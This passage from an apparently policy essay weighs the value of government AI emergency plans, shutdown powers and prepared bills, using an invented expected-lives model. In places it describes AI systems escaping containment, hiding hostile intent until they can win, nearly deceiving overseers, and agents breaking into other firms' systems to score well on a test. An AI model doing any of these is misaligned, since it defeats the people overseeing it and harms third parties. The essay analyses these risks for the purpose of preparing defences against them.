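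The two surveys are difficult to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI, through any cause, would lead to an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a similar chance to a single one of their 24 risks, with a threshold of a million deaths. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, but neither survey is precise enough to base a budget on.

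### A mixed position

Each view may be right about different causes. Misuse and malfunction could produce disasters of all sizes, while takeover remains all or nothing. Bostrom's argument assumes an AI with a plan and a reason to wait, so it doesn't apply to a faulty update. Most criminals want money or influence and would gain nothing from a total disaster.

| View | Mid-scale disasters this century | Usual causes | What they would reveal about the risk of takeover |
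|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Probably many | Misuse, malfunction and partial losses of control | A good deal, because smaller losses of control would come before a complete one |
| Bimodal | Few or none | Weak systems that happen to do unusual damage | Very little |
| Mixed | Several, perhaps many | Misuse and malfunction | Little, because takeover has a different cause |

The 2026 forecasts fit the mixed position reasonably well. Respondents most often expected a disaster with 50 deaths to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. People can expect all of these without having a view on whether a hostile system would hide.

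But the causes overlap. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could use AI to make a pathogen, and the resulting disaster might be total. And if a simple malfunction can trigger a loss of control, as Stix and colleagues argue, a bad update could start the kind of disaster that, under the mixed position, only a scheming system would cause.

Mid-scale disasters could also change the odds of a total one. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis implies that mid-scale disasters would instead raise the odds, since each would leave society less able to withstand the next. Anyone who holds the mixed position has to allow for both effects, so they cannot estimate the two kinds of risk separately and add them up.

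### What the incidents of 2026 can tell us

The year's incidents do little to decide between the views, because all of them were small and both views expect small incidents.

The absence of a mid-scale disaster so far is weak evidence for the bimodal view. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's hundred-odd notices to other organisations each concerned an incident that did at least $10,000 of damage. If the number of incidents falls by three-quarters each time the damage threshold rises tenfold, the expected number that did at least $1 billion is about 0.1. So even if the continuous view is right, a year like 2026 would usually pass without a disaster of that size.

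The agents' behaviour is slightly more informative. They broke into other companies' systems while their developers could still stop them, which suggests that some capable systems will take large risks for small gains. A stronger system that took similar risks could cause a mid-scale disaster. But these agents were mostly trying to do well on a test, and there is no good evidence that they wanted to take power. A system that wanted power and was patient enough to wait for it would not have appeared in the incident reports.

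## How much is response capacity worth on each view of severity?

Response capacity is worth having on both views. In the invented example below, it saves nearly three times as many lives on the continuous view as on the bimodal view. Almost all of those lives are saved by small reductions in the chance of a total catastrophe, and nobody has measured how large such reductions would be. Someone who counts only ordinary disasters would count far fewer lives saved and have reason to spend the money differently.

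### How capacity could save lives

Capacity can reduce the harm of a mid-scale disaster while it is under way. In the invented hospital case, fewer patients would die if staff had practised scheduling operations on paper. Call this the direct channel:

lives saved directly = chance of a mid-scale disaster × deaths in it × share of those deaths that capacity prevents

Capacity can also stop an event that would otherwise have become total, for instance if officials cut off an escaped system before it spread. Call this interception:

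lives saved by interception = chance of a total catastrophe × deaths in it × share of such catastrophes that capacity stops early

Finally, a government that has prepared may pass a better law after a mid-scale disaster, and the law may make a total catastrophe less likely:

lives saved by better law = chance of a mid-scale disaster × chance of a total catastrophe × deaths in a total catastrophe × extra cut in that chance thanks to preparation

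The law formula includes the chance of a mid-scale disaster because the law would be passed only in response to one. It also assumes that the mid-scale disaster comes before the total one.

### A worked example

The inputs here are invented. They cover the next 25 years and compare a government that has built response capacity with one that has not.

A mid-scale disaster would kill 10,000 people. It has a 30% chance of happening on the continuous view and a 3% chance on the bimodal view. A total catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and has a 5% chance on both views. Response capacity prevents 20% of the deaths in a mid-scale disaster and stops 1% of total failures early. The law that follows a mid-scale disaster cuts the chance of a total catastrophe by 10% with response capacity and by 2% without it.

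The 30% is in line with what the 2026 expert forecasts imply for disasters of about this size. The 5% is somewhat high, since the same experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% at most. The other figures are little better than guesses.

| Channel | Calculation on the continuous view | Lives saved, continuous view | Lives saved, bimodal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.30 × 10,000 × 0.20 | 600 | 60 |
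| Interception | 0.05 × 8 billion × 0.01 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Better law | 0.30 × 0.05 × 8 billion × 0.08 | 9,600,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | | About 13.6 million | About 5 million |

The direct and law channels are a tenth as large on the bimodal view as on the continuous view, because both begin with a mid-scale disaster. Interception is the same size on both views, so its share of the total rises from 29% on the continuous view to 81% on the bimodal view. Somebody who moved from the continuous to the bimodal view should therefore cut their estimate of capacity's value by about two-thirds and give much more priority to stopping failures early.

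The direct channel is very small compared with the other two, because even a tiny fraction of 8 billion is a lot of people. For the same reason, the totals are sensitive to small changes in the assumed rates. An interception rate of 0.1% would be as easy to defend as 1%, and it would lower the totals in both columns by 3.6 million lives.

### Would there be time to stop anything?

The 1% interception rate is the product of four probabilities. It would result if 20% of total failures had a visible early stage, somebody recognised the danger in time in half of those cases, an official with the authority to act did so in half of the cases that remained, and containment then worked one time in five.

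A clear legal power that ensured the official always acted would double the rate to 2% and save another 4 million lives. But if any of the chances is zero, the rate is zero too. On the strictest bimodal view, a hostile system stays hidden until it can win, so there is no early stage to intercept and interception saves no lives. Response capacity would then save about 960,000 lives, nearly all of them through better law.

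Gruetzemacher describes a more hopeful possibility, which he calls the "self-exfiltration window". This is a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped but has not yet built up backups or spread widely. It still depends on identifiable computers and networks, so responders can reach it. He also thinks credible containment measures might deter a system from trying to escape, because it would be less sure of succeeding. (A patient system might just wait longer.)

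Warning signs may appear even before a model escapes. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a developer uses a new model to automate its own research, and early estimates suggest the work is going ten times faster. Tests show that the model can find weaknesses in the software that contains it and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety staff fear that it may soon copy itself to another data centre. A few worried employees would make good whistleblowers but do not know whom to contact. The company keeps going because it expects a less careful rival to build the same thing.

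In this scenario, only people inside the company can see the early stage, so a shutdown power would be useless until somebody told the government. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend placing government-approved auditors inside developers, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. In the calculation, the auditors would raise the chance that somebody recognises the danger in time.

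Work by Mengesha and colleagues suggests which capabilities may matter most for interception. They took the capabilities needed in their existential scenarios and removed those also needed in less extreme global catastrophes. Only the abilities to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure remained. The evidence is limited because only seven scenarios counted as existential, but the result would give a government a short list of capabilities to acquire.

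Some of the loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

The formula also leaves out the harm interception may do if officials shut something down by mistake. A 1% chance of a mistaken shutdown that kills 100,000 people would mean 1,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 4 million lives interception saves but more than the direct channel saves. Gruetzemacher expects the most drastic shutdowns to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. A 1% chance of mistakenly ordering one that killed 400 million would cancel the whole benefit of interception. This is a strong argument for powers that start with small steps.

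### Plans, powers or prepared bills?

As a rough simplification, plans mainly serve the direct channel, emergency powers serve interception, and prepared bills serve the law channel. On that assumption, bills save the most lives on the continuous view, followed by powers and then plans, while on the bimodal view powers rank first, bills second and plans last. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for bills and powers to trade places.

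| Input | Value in the example | Powers overtake bills on the continuous view | Bills overtake powers on the bimodal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mid-scale disaster | 30% or 3% | Below 12.5% | Above 12.5% |
| Share of total failures stopped early | 1% | Above 2.4% | Below 0.24% |
| Extra cut in total risk from a better law | 8% | Below 3.3% | Above 33% |
| Chance of a total catastrophe | 5% | Never | Never |
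| Deaths in a total catastrophe | 8 billion | Never | Never |
| Deaths in a mid-scale disaster | 10,000 | Never | Never |
| Share of mid-scale deaths prevented | 20% | Never | Never |

The chance of a total catastrophe appears in both formulas and cancels out, so people who disagree about it can still agree on whether powers or bills should come first. To do that, they need to agree on how often mid-scale disasters happen, how often responders could stop a total failure, and how much a good law would help.

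Someone who is unsure which view is right can average the two, weighting each by its probability. Bills come first for anyone who gives the continuous view more than about a 35% chance of being right.

That result is less secure than it looks, because the 8% has to be an average over all mid-scale disasters, including those after which legislators pass nothing. If a prepared bill delivered the extra 8% but passed after only 40% of disasters, the average would be 3.2%, just low enough to put powers first on the continuous view. Given the record of crises that led to no law, 40% seems optimistic. The average would fall further if some of the total risk came before the first mid-scale disaster.

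Cost, however, favors bills, because they are cheap to draft. On the bimodal view, bills save 24% as many lives as powers do, but they would probably cost less than 24% as much as the powers and the people needed to use them. If so, they would save more lives per dollar.

Plans come last in nearly every version. Even a plan that prevented every death in the mid-scale disaster would save only 3,000 lives on the continuous view. Plans would rank above powers on that view only if the chance of a total catastrophe were below about one in 130,000, and above bills as well only if it were below one in 320,000.

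Governments still need plans. An official with the power to shut down a system needs a plan that lists what depends on it, and legislators would have trouble passing anything while the response was failing. The ranking is best used to decide where to put extra effort once the basics are in place.

### If only ordinary disasters count

Many officials will not accept a calculation dominated by human extinction. A budget office might count only the kinds of losses that countries have suffered before. In the example, response capacity then saves 600 lives on the continuous view and 60 on the bimodal view.

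A better law could also prevent a later mid-scale disaster. If a second disaster were as likely as the first and the law cut its chance by an extra 8%, the law would save another 72 lives on the continuous view and fewer than one on the bimodal view. Plans now rank first, with bills far behind in second place. Powers to order drastic shutdowns may do net harm, because the risk of a mistake remains and the benefit of possibly stopping a catastrophe is no longer counted.

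At $13 million per life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2023, 600 lives are worth $7.8 billion and 60 lives $780 million. Over 25 years, a government could spend up to $312 million a year on the continuous view, or $31 million on the bimodal view, before the costs exceeded the benefits. These sums ignore interest. Either budget would pay for a capable team, but $31 million a year would cover little of the cost if thousands of hospitals had to keep manual fallbacks.

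Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, provide a benchmark for the return on preparedness spending. They matched federal spending in about 3,100 American counties with property and crop damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural events. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.

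Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. Spending 1% more on preparedness, or $6.7 million, prevented about 0.1% of the damage, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 for each extra dollar. Flood defences also keep working for years, so Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15, after allowing for interest and wear.

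To match that return through lives saved alone, the government in the example could spend only about $21 million a year under the continuous view and $2 million, enough to fund a small office, under the bimodal view.

The study gives little support for assuming that AI response teams would return the same $15. Its preparedness category includes flood control, protection against beach erosion and other work to reduce future damage. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve the response, such as training for first responders, they found no significant effect. That estimate was imprecise, and the damage data left out deaths and injuries, the harms that emergency crews do most to prevent. Still, the closest AI equivalents to a levee are a hospital that can run on paper and an automatic cut-off, which are not much like a task force. The $15 is also an average, so if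 governments fund the best projects first, additional spending will return less per dollar.

Economists who include extinction reach very different budgets. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much an ideal planner acting for society would pay to avoid an existential catastrophe from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance of one.) In the model, even a planner who put the risk at about 1% would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year. The model assumes that advanced AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would mean losing a very rich future.

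That price is for removing the whole risk. In the worked example, response capacity removes about 3.4% of the risk on the continuous view and 1.2% on the bimodal view. If value scaled in proportion, which is a crude assumption, capacity would be worth between 0.12% and 0.34% of consumption. US households consume about $20 trillion a year, so this comes to roughly $25 billion to $68 billion. The budget office's figures were $31 million and $312 million. Most of the disagreement about how much to spend on response capacity probably comes from this choice about what to count, and evidence about emergency plans cannot settle that choice.

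### Why governments may spend too little

Healy and Malhotra also found that presidents' parties gained votes in counties that received disaster relief, about one for every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote. The effect of relief came from payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, while nearly all preparedness spending went to things that whole communities share.

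Federal budgets fit those incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) puts preparedness at 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) agree that the government spends too little on prevention but dispute that voters prefer this. In their surveys, 69% of Americans preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Majorities still supported prevention when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving the answer that sounded respectable.

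Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes and Gilens and colleagues mostly measured opinions. Voters who support building levees cannot reward a president for a levee they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues suggest that preparedness gets little publicity and that officials underestimate support for it. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness.

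This problem is especially bad for AI response capacity. On the bimodal view, most of its value comes from interception, and if interception works, the public sees at most an odd and expensive shutdown. Some voters would conclude that officials had overreacted, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

A visible local programme might win more votes. In the late 1990s FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparedness under Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the White House, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle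 whose damage it had reportedly helped to limit.

### Does it take effort away from prevention?

Critics could accept these benefits and still object that the same effort would do more good in preventing disasters. The worked example partly supports this objection. A prevention programme that lowered the chance of a total catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% would save an expected 8 million lives, which is more than response capacity saves on the bimodal view but less than it saves on the continuous view. If the two cost the same and a government could afford only one, the better choice would depend on which view was right.

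Governments rarely have to choose between funding incident response and funding the prevention of worse AI disasters. Hospital managers who practise working on paper would not otherwise be working on AI alignment, and employing a few people to draft bills costs very little by government standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that incident response and resilience are necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, and that the most capable AI will probably cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which focuses mainly on the worst case, also lists emergency response plans for developers and the US government among its research questions.

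The objection is stronger for expert staff and political attention. An expert at Britain's AI Security Institute who spends a month on exercises is not testing models that month. A minister who has announced an emergency plan may feel less need to do anything else about AI that year. Governments could reduce the conflict by giving response work to people with other skills, such as emergency planners and hospital engineers, and saving the model experts for tasks only they can do.

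Successful prevention can also change which disasters are left to respond to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that if a measure mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes, a smaller share of the remaining ones will be recoverable, even though the total risk has fallen. Suppose there are 100 possible catastrophes, 90 of them recoverable, and a new safeguard prevents 60 recoverable ones and two of the others. The recoverable share drops from 90% to 79% (30 of the remaining 38). Safeguards like this would make disasters look more bimodal, so governments that did well at prevention would have reason to shift their response budgets towards interception.

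### Could it make people careless?

Flood defences encourage people to build on the land behind them, so a flood that gets past the defences does more damage. Geographers call this the "levee effect". AI response capacity could have a similar effect. If officials believed they could shut down any dangerous system, they might allow developers to take more risks.

A little carelessness would be enough to cancel the benefits of response capacity. On the continuous view, capacity would do net harm if it raised the chance of a total catastrophe from 5% to more than 5.17%. On the bimodal view, the limit is about 5.06%. Nobody could detect a change that small, so a government's response capacity could do net harm without the government ever knowing.

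This is the most serious objection to response capacity, and no measurement settles it. Gruetzemacher's argument for resilience even gives it some support. If leaders are more willing to order a shutdown when they know society can cope with one, they might also be more willing to approve a risky model in the first place.

The size of the effect probably depends on what the capacity consists of. A published plan that nobody has tested is the most dangerous kind, because it reassures people but does little else. The levees in New Orleans were a similar case. The federal government expanded flood protection there after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

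Exercises tend to reduce overconfidence, because officials find out what they cannot do. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not conclude that the government could shut down any system it wanted. A government could also publish the failures from its drills and the kinds of emergency its plans cannot handle, although security officials would want to keep some of that secret. Above all, it should not accept response capacity as a reason to relax a safety requirement. If a developer argues that it can skip a test because the state has a shutdown power, regulators should judge the argument as if that power did not exist.

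### Laws aimed at the wrong failure

The law channel contributes the most on the continuous view, and it can also do the most damage. If the prepared law raises the chance of a total catastrophe by 5%, whereas an improvised law would have lowered it by 2%, the law channel adds 8.4 million deaths on the continuous view and 840,000 on the bimodal view. Capacity as a whole then adds about 4.4 million deaths on the continuous view but still saves about 3.2 million lives on the bimodal view. The quality of draft laws matters more when disasters give legislators more chances to act.

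On the continuous view, the total turns negative once the prepared law raises the risk by more than about 1.3%. A law could plausibly do that by persuading a government to race ahead of a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. In the model, a warning shot alone is unlikely to change the race, and under some conditions it speeds it up. A warning shot helps only if it is bad enough to make governments change what the racers stand to gain or lose, for instance by holding them liable for the harm they cause.

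A prepared bill that covers only incident reporting would therefore do little about a race, however well drafted. In the formula, its additional reduction in total risk might be close to zero, and it would mostly help detect future incidents. This is a reason to include liability among the drafts.

Even a law that does no harm may address the wrong danger, as American disaster spending did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending to prepare for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire services, fell from $1.59 per person in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle. They attribute the fall to a shift in focus towards terrorism, and Hurricane Katrina struck less than a year after the 2004 cycle ended.

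Leicht expects policymakers to make this kind of mistake with AI. As a partial remedy, he proposes that people who worry about advanced AI work with groups that have other concerns, such as trade unions. If the first big shock involves jobs or faked videos, legislators will consult those groups first, and allies among them could ask for a law that also covers more dangerous failures.

The mixed position, on which misuse and malfunction cause mid-scale disasters while takeover remains all or nothing, strengthens this objection. Suppose that only one mid-scale disaster in four leads to a law relevant to takeover. The average extra cut in total risk then falls from 8% to 2%, and the law channel saves 2.4 million lives instead of 9.6 million. That puts powers ahead of bills even though mid-scale disasters are as common as on the continuous view. A government that holds the mixed position should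 still draft bills on hospital fallbacks and faulty updates, because these would reduce ordinary losses. But it should not expect those bills to reduce takeover risk much, and it would need to draft a separate bill for that purpose.
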